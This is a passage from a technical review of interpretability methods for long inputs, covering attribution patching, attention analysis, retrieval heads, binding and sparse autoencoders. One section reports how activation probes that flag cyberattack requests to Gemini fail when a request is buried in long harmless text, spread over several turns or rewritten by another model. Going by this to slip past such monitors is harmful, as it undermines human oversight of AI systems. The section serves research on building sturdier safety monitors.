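Analysing attention can take much less memory than 31 TB. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, which halves the total. If five layers in six also used a 1,024-token window, as in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, it would fall below 3 TB, which is still a lot. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Stream* that the usual ways of analysing attention need terabytes of memory beyond 100,000 tokens. But a researcher who only wants to know where the last token attends needs one row of each pattern, and those rows take about 307 MB for all 1,536 heads. Researchers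 need the full patterns only when they don't know in advance which rows matter.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Attribution patching avoids the repeated runs because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the input is. Each pass still takes longer as the input grows, and the researcher has to store the activations. With 128 numbers per head, the outputs of all the heads at 100,000 positions take about 39 GB for each forward pass.

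*AtP* recommends using the estimates to rank components, then patching the highest-ranked ones to measure their real effects. At ten seconds per run, patching the top 1,000 would take less than three hours. Patching catches components that the estimates overrate, but not important ones ranked too low to be checked. The paper traces many of these misses to saturation and cancellation.

Saturation is the error described earlier, in which an attention weight close to 0 or 1 has almost no gradient. Suppose a head's score for one position exceeds the log-sum-exp of its scores for all the others by 7. The softmax then gives that position a weight of 0.999, and the gradient of the weight with respect to the score is only 0.0009. A patch that lowers the score by 10 would reduce the weight by 0.95, to 0.047. The gradient estimate of that drop is 0.009, about a hundred times too small.

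The paper's fix, recomputing the attention weights, leaves the gradient to cover only what happens afterwards. For a patched query, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{I} = \big(\alpha_{\text{patched}} - \alpha_{\text{clean}}\big) \cdot \nabla_{\alpha} M,$$

where $\alpha$ is the row of attention weights for that query and $M$ is the output measure. Keys are harder because changing one key affects the weights for every later query. A simple implementation would take time proportional to the cube of the input's length, but the paper gives one that grows only with the square. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

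Cancellation occurs when a component affects the output by two routes that nearly offset each other. Suppose its direct effect is +1.00 and its effect through a later layer is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total falls to +0.01, making the component look a tenth as important as it is.

To expose such components, the method repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates:

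$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_{\text{without layer } \ell}\big|$$

In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 46 layers leaves the original estimate of 0.01. The average is about 0.03, three times the original estimate but well short of the true effect of 0.10. The correction helps move the component up the ranking but does not reliably measure its effect. It also takes 48 backward passes in a 48-layer model, or about half that if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

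In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with far fewer runs than the alternatives, and the saturation fix improved it further. The cancellation fix mattered less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differed from prompt to prompt. But the three individual prompts had at most 16 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on long inputs. In mixture-of-experts models, an early edit in a long input can also make many later positions switch experts, and gradients don't capture these switches.

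### Learning the errors from a few patches

Researchers have since tried to correct the estimates further, either by adding second-order terms or by measuring some of the errors directly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* measures some of the errors. On a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign. The method divides components into eight groups by estimated effect size, patches a few from each group, and compares the results with the estimates. It shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the median error, then uses the remaining runs to patch the components with the largest estimates.

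Suppose the errors in a sample of five are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.40. The median is −0.02, which is a sensible correction for most components. The mean is +0.064, which would push most estimates in the wrong direction. The median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task in the paper.

With 256 patches per layer, the method's average error in Gemma-2-9B was 17% to 26% lower than the error from patching only the components with the largest estimates for the same amount of time. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover 1% of a layer's neurons, the error was 14% to 18% lower. The choice of sample matters, because the shift increased the overall error in eight of nine cases when the researchers took the median error from the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma, both the new method and the simpler one found nearly all of the ten largest effects,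 so the correction mainly improves the estimates for less important components.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can measure a component's typical error on some prompts and subtract it on others. On factual questions, this correction reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% without patching the new prompts, but on name tracking in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%.

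A fixed number of patches would be especially useful for long inputs. At ten seconds per run, 256 patches in each of 48 layers would take about 34 hours, compared with 49 years for the full sweep. However, the experiments used dense models and short, controlled tasks, and counted each neuron once rather than once per position. It isn't known whether the errors at distant positions in a long document would share a sign.

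### Patching spans instead of tokens

Researchers can also reduce the number of runs by patching larger pieces of the input. Dividing 100,000 tokens into 1,000 spans of 100 tokens would reduce the 153.6 million runs to about 1.5 million. Patching a span's whole residual stream at each layer, instead of each head separately, would take 48,000 runs. Researchers could then search inside the spans with large effects. If only one position mattered, repeatedly halving the input would find it in about 17 rounds.

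*AtP* tested general versions of this idea, which group components into blocks and search the blocks with the largest effects. It also tested patching random subsets. In that method, the estimated effect of component $n$ is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \overline{I}_{\text{runs that patch } n} - \overline{I}_{\text{runs that do not}},$$

where each $\overline{I}$ is an average effect over many runs. Both methods assume that effects roughly add up. If two neighbouring sentences push an answer in opposite directions, patching them together may show almost no effect, and the search would skip the span.

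These methods needed more runs than attribution patching in the paper's tests, but those tests used small components and short prompts. Gradients may be less accurate for whole layers or residual streams, because larger changes are more likely to have nonlinear effects. The paper suggests that group patching could be useful for these large components in long contexts, but leaves this to future work. The redefinition view is another reason to try spans, since a sentence or paragraph may be a better unit of explanation than a token.

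In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues consider how to attribute a long sequence of generated tokens to the tokens that influenced it. With existing methods, the number of operations grows with the square of the sequence's length. These methods also assign much of the credit to the model's own reasoning. Suppose a report lists costs of 40 and 50, and the model writes "the total is 90" before answering 90. An attribution method may credit the answer almost entirely to the 90 in the reasoning, although a researcher probably wants to know which figures in the report it came from.

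### Why attribution graphs suit short prompts

Attribution graphs have a different scaling problem, because each active latent is a potential node. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a graph of Gemma-2-2B for a short factual prompt routinely contains 600 to 5,000 latents. The paper's graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has 1,182 latents, nearly 150 per word, even after pruning removed those with little influence. At that rate, a 100,000-token input would produce about 15 million, rather than the ten million estimated earlier. A 48-layer model would also need 4.8 million error nodes, one for each layer and position.

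The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. A table of every possible connection among 7,500 nodes has 56 million entries, while one for 15 million nodes has 225 trillion, so software limits the number of nodes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, kept only the 7,500 most influential latents because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. With that limit, tracing one output took a minute or two in Qwen3-14B, the largest model they traced.

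A limit of 7,500 latents allows 375 per token on a 20-token prompt, but only about one for every 13 tokens on a 100,000-token prompt. That may be enough if the answer depends on a single sentence. It is more likely to fail if the model combines weak evidence from many pages, because each piece may have too little influence to stay in the graph.

Even a short graph takes a long time to read. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced researcher. They developed an automatic method for grouping related latents, which runs the model on four or five variations of the prompt, records where each latent is active and uses rules to sort the latents. For the Dallas prompt, it sorted 458 of the 1,182 latents into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". These groups carried 53% of the influence from the input to the output, compared with 30% for a published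 manual grouping of 21 latents.

To test the groups, the researchers suppressed the latents for one state and amplified those for Texas to make the model answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 for the human grouping and none for random latents. In tests on four kinds of fact, the method redirected 19% to 78% of answers, while random latents redirected at most 8%. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each pair. The method also requires variations with the same structure, which are easy to write for a question about capitals but much harder for a long document.

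### What frozen attention leaves out

Even with more memory, these graphs would show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position, because attention is frozen. Kamath and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions an Aunt Sally in its first sentence and breaks off after the word "Aunt" in its second, and the model correctly adds "Sally". The original graph correctly shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain how the model found the right name.

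The omission matters more with long inputs. If a person asks a model about one clause in a 300-page contract, the hard part of the task is often finding the clause. A graph with frozen attention would show the answer coming from the correct clause but would not explain how the model found it.

Researchers can sometimes fill the gap by intervening in the full model, where attention can change. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen3 models complete rhyming couplets and found latents that activate near the end of the second line. Interventions showed that these latents make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it gets the rhyme. But this approach requires a good guess about which latents to change.

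Graph quality scores can also hide the omission. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. Their graphs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B have replacement scores of about 0.8, meaning about 80% of the influence from input to output passes through latents rather than error nodes. However, they calculate these scores with attention frozen, so a graph could score 1.0 without explaining any attention patterns. They name attention as an important next step.

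### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath and colleagues explain attention by breaking down the score that a head calculates before the softmax. The score depends on the residual stream at the query position, $x_q$, and at the key position, $x_k$. If a sparse autoencoder approximates each as a sum of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

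Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of latents at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Extra terms for biases and reconstruction errors make the sum exact. The largest terms show which pairs of features most increase the head's attention to that position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads seem to attend both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles.

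A researcher also needs to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is difficult when the latents are many layers apart, because information can pass through a different head in each layer or skip the layer altogether. With 32 heads per layer, there are about 1.5 quadrillion such routes through ten layers. The researchers avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is then

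$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\;\alpha^{(h)}_{t,s},$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices with which the head reads and writes information, and $\alpha^{(h)}_{t,s}$ is its attention weight between the two positions.

The drawback is that edges through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. The researchers also tried multitoken transcoders, which Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes as dictionaries that imitate attention, with each latent using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. These avoid the problem of counting routes, but their errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

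Kamath and colleagues tested their explanations on individual prompts of a few lines at most, and they give no overall fidelity score. When they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally" only in selected heads, the model predicted other aunts' names. They had to suppress the latents in 3% to 10% of all heads, possibly because later heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

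In another test, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads responded when the colour matched the fruit and others when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. These are good tests of particular mechanisms, but the method doesn't always trace the computation back to its start. On a multiple-choice question, it identified latents that marked the correct answer, but error nodes hid how the model had worked out that it was correct.

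The method explains attention scores rather than attention weights, and a position's weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose one position scores 10 and every other position scores 0. The softmax gives that position 99.6% of the attention among 100 tokens but only 18% among 100,000, although its score and the feature pairs that produce it are the same. Explaining the weight in a long input therefore requires explaining why thousands of other positions score low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores but have no automatic way to find the important ones.

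The number of feature pairs is another obstacle. If each position has 100 active latents, a single score is a sum over 10,000 pairs, and one head's scores for one query over 100,000 positions involve a billion pairs. In many models, rotary embeddings also make the score depend on the distance between the two tokens, and this information isn't in the residual stream. If a document mentions several aunts, distance may help determine which one the head selects. The researchers leave this question for later.

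OpenMOSS, a group that develops open interpretability tools, gives attention its own nodes in the graph. Lin and colleagues describe its "complete replacement models", which use transcoders for the feed-forward layers and a dictionary called Low-Rank Sparse Attention for the attention layers. These models produced the Qwen3-1.7B attention graphs described earlier. Lin and colleagues use the short prompt about Dallas as their example and report no fidelity scores.

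Both methods still require training dictionaries for every layer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a few directions along which a head's queries and keys have to align to produce a high score. In language models, it found such directions for categories of meaning and for binding, the way a model keeps track of which properties belong to which item. A handful of directions per head would be much easier to check over a long input than a billion feature pairs.

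A description of an attention head may still depend on the text researchers used to find it. The Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis, a tool for visualising attention heads, notes that heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a narrow dataset. Kamath and colleagues don't expect their labels for heads to cover everything those heads do.

### Tracing fewer attention links

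Most of the 10 billion entries in a long attention pattern are probably close to zero, so a tracing method could ignore them. Rosser and colleagues' version of this idea, Sparse Tracing, uses dynamic sparse attention, which selects positions according to the input. If a method kept 100 positions for each query and used six bytes to store each position and its weight, all 1,536 heads would take about 92 GB, compared with 31 TB for the full patterns.

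Keeping only a head's largest attention weights can discard information, because many small weights can add up to a large share of the total. If a head gives 40% of its attention to one position and spreads the rest evenly over 60,000 others, each of those gets a weight of 0.00001. Keeping the 100 largest weights would preserve only about 40% of the total and could remove the information that the head collects from the document as a whole. A researcher can check for this by running the model with only the selected links between positions and seeing whether its output changes. Even if the output stays the same, those links only show where information could have travelled, and they don't explain why the heads attend to those positions.

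One can also train the model itself to use fewer attention links. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment with two further-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one ordinary and one sparse, with an input limit of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version used about 0.4% of its attention links. If that is a share of the links that causal masking allows, each head used about 16 links per token on average at full length.

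The sparse model performed about as well as the ordinary one. On a test that hides a fact in a long text, the sparse model scored 0.919 and the ordinary one 0.918. On a similar test with a hidden passkey, they scored 0.922 and 0.925, respectively. Both tests require the model to find one conspicuous item, so they don't show whether the sparse model combines information from many places as well as the ordinary one does.

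A circuit found in the sparse model explains that model, which may not solve the task in the same way as the original. Keeping a fixed percentage of links also leaves a large number of them when the input is long. At 100,000 tokens, 0.4% of the causal links would be 20 million per head, or about 31 billion in a model with 1,536 heads. At 8,192 tokens, the experiment measured performance but did not trace circuits, and the paper describes interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

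## Whether findings from short prompts hold in long contexts

A finding from short prompts can fail on long inputs for two reasons. The model may use a different mechanism on long inputs, or it may use the same mechanism but a tool trained on short text gives wrong results. For example, if a probe trained on single questions misses a harmful request in a 500-page document, researchers can't tell from the miss alone whether the model represents the request differently or the extra tokens made the probe less accurate.

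### Attention heads that copy from the input

The best-known mechanism for using long inputs is the retrieval head, an attention head that copies information from wherever it appears. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads with a test that hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question about it. While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the position it attends to most is in the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. The head's score is

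$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|},$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. Only 3% to 6% of the heads in each model scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored zero. On new needles, masking the 50 highest-scoring heads (about 5% of the total) pushed every model's test score below 50%, while masking 50 random heads lowered it much less. A model tended to give part of the answer when only the strongest heads were masked, and made one up when more were masked.

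Retrieval heads also matter outside this artificial test. In Mistral 7B, masking them lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. Masking them also hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question, but had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

The most relevant evidence that findings from short prompts carry over to long contexts comes from comparing Llama 2 7B, which accepts 4,000 tokens, with a version trained further to accept 80,000. The retrieval scores of the two models' attention heads had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 for models from different families. The further-trained model therefore seems to reuse heads that the original already had. Mixtral's heads also matched those of Mistral 7B, the dense model it probably descends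 from, but this does not show whether Mixtral's experts keep their roles as inputs get longer.

The correlation depends mostly on a few strong heads, because so many others score close to zero. Averaging over all lengths also hides whether a head that copies from 1,000 tokens still does so from 50,000. The score counts only literal copying, so it misses a head that finds the right paragraph when the model paraphrases it. A later method, QRHead, instead selects heads by how strongly they attend from the question to the relevant text in realistic tasks. *DySCO* (2026) builds on QRHead because the heads QRHead selects generalise well across subjects and long-context reasoning tasks.

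### Different heads for different tokens

A fixed list of retrieval heads also doesn't show that different heads copy different tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored each head at every token of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied a given token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least one. In Qwen3-8B, an average of 20 heads copied a given token, and 415 of 1,152 copied at least one.

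They argue that a fixed list of heads captures little of this activity. Their evidence is the Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one) between the heads that copied a token and the heads with the best average scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.35 with the top 20 heads and 0.12 with the top 100.

The second figure suggests the opposite. Even if all 13 heads that copied a token were in the top 100, the similarity would be only 13/100, or 0.13, so the measured 0.1236 implies that nearly all of them were. By the same calculation, roughly two-thirds were in the top 20. Different heads copy different tokens, but most of them belong to a fixed pool of about a tenth of the model's heads. This fits the earlier finding that weaker retrieval heads respond only to certain parts of a needle.

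Lin and colleagues also masked the heads that copied each token and had the model write the token again. This lowered accuracy far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as they masked up to 20 heads per token, even though other strong retrieval heads started copying in their place. The comparison is biased toward this result, because the researchers masked the heads they had just seen copying the token, while some heads on the fixed list were inactive at that moment. Still, a circuit traced for one word of an answer could easily omit heads that the model needs for the next word.

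### Looking up which item goes with which

Finding one conspicuous sentence is easier than binding, which means keeping track of which items go together, such as which of 20 customers ordered which product. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied binding in *Mixing Mechanisms* using lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one of the pairs.

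A model could use position to work out what Tim loves. Tim is in the fourth pair, so the answer is the food in that pair. Earlier work found strong evidence for this mechanism in lists of two or three pairs. The model could also use a lexical mechanism, which searches for the food bound to the name "Tim", or a reflexive mechanism, in which a pointer that originated at the answer leads back to it.

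The reflexive mechanism is roundabout because attention runs only backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later. So the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea", but it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea" and follow it when the question mentions tea.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used activation patching to separate the three. They wrote a second list in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and asked what Ann loves. At the last layer before the model looks up the answer, they copied the last token's residual stream from this run into the run that asked about Tim. If the copied vector meant "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it meant "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original list, and if it was a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

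"Pie" was also the correct answer in the second run, so the researchers had to check that they had copied a pointer and not the answer itself. They replaced "pie" with "cod", a word that wasn't in the original list. The model didn't answer "cod" after the same patch, but it did when they patched one layer later, where the vector already contained the answer.

With 20 groups of items, position determined nearly all of Gemma 2 2B's answers at the two ends of the list but only about 20% in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from nearby groups, as if the model encoded position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. The pattern recurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Two of these models were tested on lists of every length from 3 to 20 groups, and they relied less on position for the middle groups as the lists got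 longer.

They summarised the behaviour in a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The first term is a bell curve that widens in the middle of the list, and the other two are sharp spikes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average for Gemma 2 2B. Predicting only the group at the exact position scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by treating all groups as equally likely.

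The 0.44 score understates how useful position is, because a prediction that puts everything on one group scores poorly even on near misses. The bell curve alone scored about 0.76. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over 150 patches, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean it predicts 95% of individual answers.

Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers padded the short lists with filler to match the length of the list of 20. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. But a list of 20 short clauses is only a few hundred tokens long. In a second experiment, with up to 500 tokens of filler between groups and about 10,000 tokens in all, Gemma 2 2B relied less on the lexical mechanism. It also lost nearly all positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Some of this change may be because Gemma 2 accepts only 8,192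 tokens.

These experiments are evidence against the prediction that circuits found in short prompts persist in long ones. A researcher who studied only lists of two or three pairs would find the positional mechanism and wrongly expect it to handle the middle of a list of 20. The patching method worked at every list length in the study, but the conclusion that earlier researchers had drawn from short lists did not hold for longer ones.

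### When only some layers reach distant text

The retrieval-head studies mostly used models in which every layer can attend to the whole input. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, only the five global layers can do this. Each of the other 25 layers attends within a 1,024-token window, so together they can carry information forward by at most about 25,600 tokens. A fact 100,000 tokens back therefore has to pass through a global layer.

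This restricts lookups that take more than one step. To find out where an author's sister lives, a model may first have to find the sister's name and then her city. If both facts are far back in the context, the second lookup can only happen in a later global layer, or after the model has written out the name and searches again while generating the next token.

On a 500-token prompt, by contrast, the windowed layers can attend to everything. A circuit traced on such a prompt could run through a windowed head that couldn't attend to the same fact in a book, where it may fall outside the window. The architecture makes this possible, but the retrieval studies discussed here don't show how often it happens. Researchers should therefore test a retrieval circuit in such models with the relevant text more than one window away before treating it as general.

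Sparse attention has a different risk, because each head can attend to only some positions. A fixed pattern may exclude the relevant token. If the model selects positions by content, it first has to select the right one, and an edit can change that selection abruptly, much as an edit can make a router switch experts. A patch could then alter both what a head copies and which positions it can copy from.

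Linear attention and state-space models compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary, usually before the question arrives, so the summary may omit a detail that later matters. Singh notes that the approximation in Performer, a linear method, weakens sharply focused attention, which a retrieval head needs to pick out a single token. He found only limited evidence of precise retrieval in Mamba.

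Many developers therefore combine recurrent layers with some ordinary attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed the attention from three such hybrids (two sizes of RecurrentGemma, and Jamba-Mini-1.6). Retrieval accuracy fell to 0%, and better prompting didn't help. Keeping 15% of the attention heads left retrieval nearly perfect and preserved 84% of performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They conclude that these models depend entirely on attention for retrieval.

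Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, turned a trained transformer into a hybrid of attention heads and recurrent components. They disabled heads on a synthetic retrieval task to find the essential ones, kept those, and trained the recurrent components to imitate the rest. In a model with a billion parameters, keeping 10 heads, or 2% of the total, recovered more than 95% of the original's performance on tasks that rely heavily on retrieval. Because they retrained everything around those heads, the result shows that 10 heads can be enough, but not that the original model used only those 10 for retrieval.

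Both experiments agree with Wu and colleagues that a small share of heads does most of the retrieval, which is encouraging for the carry-over view. But they don't show that recurrent layers can't retrieve, because training a hybrid with attention available puts little pressure on its other layers to learn retrieval. In the synthetic experiments of *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids beat pure transformers at looking up short sequences of tokens, including on inputs longer than those in training, but pure transformers were better at lookup by position. Hybrids may therefore combine binding mechanisms in different proportions from the transformers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied.

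These ablations show which components a hybrid needs for retrieval, but they don't identify a complete circuit, because they don't trace how the question reaches the right head or how later layers use what that head copies. None of the studies above traces the same complete circuit at both 100 and 100,000 tokens.

### Probes trained on short prompts

The other possibility is that the model's representation stays the same and the tool fails. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) encountered this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attacks in their short-prompt data had fewer than 10,000 tokens. They built long tests by surrounding requests with code from public repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

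A probe scores each token and then combines the scores into one score for the whole prompt. The simplest probe takes the mean. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +10 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is +0.1, so the probe flags the request. If 900,000 more harmless tokens are added to the prompt, the mean falls to about −1 and the probe misses the request.

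Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger the probe 0.1% of the time. One of 900,000 tokens would trigger it 59% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns which ones should count most. But as in an attention head, unimportant tokens can together take most of the softmax's total weight when there are very many of them. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the probe raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts but missed 87.88% of the long attacks, although they at one point describe it as raising too many alarms on long prompts.

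Their solution combines averaging with a maximum. For each window of 10 tokens ending at position $t$, the probe computes

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. The probe then takes the highest $\bar v_t$ in the prompt. Averaging within the window reduces the influence of a single stray token, and the maximum keeps distant text from diluting a harmful passage. The table gives the results on long prompts.

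| Method | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, scored by maximum | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.06% |

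The rolling-window probe performed almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times as much compute to train. This suggests that the information in individual activations remained readable at nearly a million tokens, and that the older probes failed mostly because of how they combined it. The attention probe results support the same explanation, since taking the maximum of the token scores reduced missed attacks from 87.88% to zero, though it also caused many false alarms.

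The test suits the new rolling-window probe because the researchers inserted each harmful request as a compact passage before, after or between the repositories, and a short window works well on compact passages. An attacker could instead spread a request over many messages. On conversations that became malicious over several turns, the probe missed 26.25% of attacks, compared with 13.51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, even though those prompts were not long. Handling long inputs therefore doesn't make the probe reliable on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

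### Sparse autoencoders beyond their training length

Sparse autoencoders process one position at a time, so they don't have to combine scores across a prompt. They can still fail if activations late in a long text differ from those in training. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They cut every training document off at 1,024 tokens, about 1% of the length of a 100,000-token input.

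They also tested the dictionaries on longer text, using 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. This modest decline in performance at eight times the training length supports using such dictionaries on inputs of a few thousand tokens.

He and colleagues conclude that the decline levels off at around 8,192 tokens, but their test stopped there, so it can't rule out a further decline at 100,000 tokens. The long documents also came from a different collection than the training text, so some of the 12% may reflect the documents' subject or style. Reconstruction error is also weak evidence of whether a latent still means the same thing. For example, a latent might be labelled "legal contracts" based on short passages in which it marked a single clause.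 In a long contract, it could become active on every page and still reconstruct activations well.

Changes in dictionary error near the beginning of a text are better documented. *Gemma Scope* (2024) measured error by token position for dictionaries in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. For attention outputs, the error rose over the first 100 tokens and was nearly flat after that. For feed-forward outputs, it peaked at about the tenth token and then declined slightly. For the residual stream, it rose for longer before levelling off, perhaps because the residual stream accumulates more information from earlier text. Dictionaries for the residual stream may therefore be the most important to test on long inputs.

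Even research on how long features last uses short sequences. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries that learn a separate timescale for each latent, trained on 256-token sequences in the main experiments. When the researchers varied the training length from 32 to 512 tokens in Pythia-160M, the median persistence coefficient rose only from 0.122 to 0.151. They call the estimates stable, but the 95th percentile rose more in absolute terms, from 0.394 to 0.502, and the most persistent latents matter most for long documents. The experiment measured only the learned timescales, so it doesn't show whether a dictionary trained on 32-token sequences reconstructs activations at position 512.

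No one seems to have published a test of a public SAE at 100,000 tokens, though such a test wouldn't require training new SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers could place the same passage after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of other text, check whether the same latents activate, and measure how much the model's predictions worsen when reconstructions replace the original activations.

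## Whether images, audio and text share features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that accepts both text and images. They trained the SAEs only on text, but some latents also responded to images. One latent was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to pictures of it. Latents for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure responded to relevant images too.

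This raised hopes because, if image tokens used the same features as words, researchers could read them with existing text dictionaries, which already have labels. Training new dictionaries takes a lot of compute, and image latents are hard to label. For example, a latent active on part of a photograph of a dog could stand for dogs, for one breed or for what the dog is doing.

The examples show that some latents respond to both text and images, but not how many. Templeton and colleagues picked latents that were easy to interpret and published no figure for the share that respond to both. Their largest dictionary had 33.6 million latents, about 35% of which were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. Even if only one in a thousand of those active latents responded to both, the researchers would have had nearly 12,000 to choose from. A latent could also respond to a picture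 of the bridge without affecting the model's answer about it.

### The layer where image tokens start to match text features

A more systematic test applies a text dictionary to many images and counts the matches. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, did this at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model. They connected it to the vision encoder of CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. They trained only the linear projector between the two, so the language model was unchanged and the public Gemma Scope SAEs still fitted it.

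On 5,000 examples, they measured how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the image tokens and how many latents this took. For comparison, they ran the same SAEs on prompts that gave the relevant information in words. They also calculated a match rate on 1,000 images. For each image, they found the three latents with the highest activations on any of its 256 tokens, excluding latents that were active on too many inputs to be informative. GPT-4o then judged whether at least one of the three latents' labels strongly matched something in the picture.

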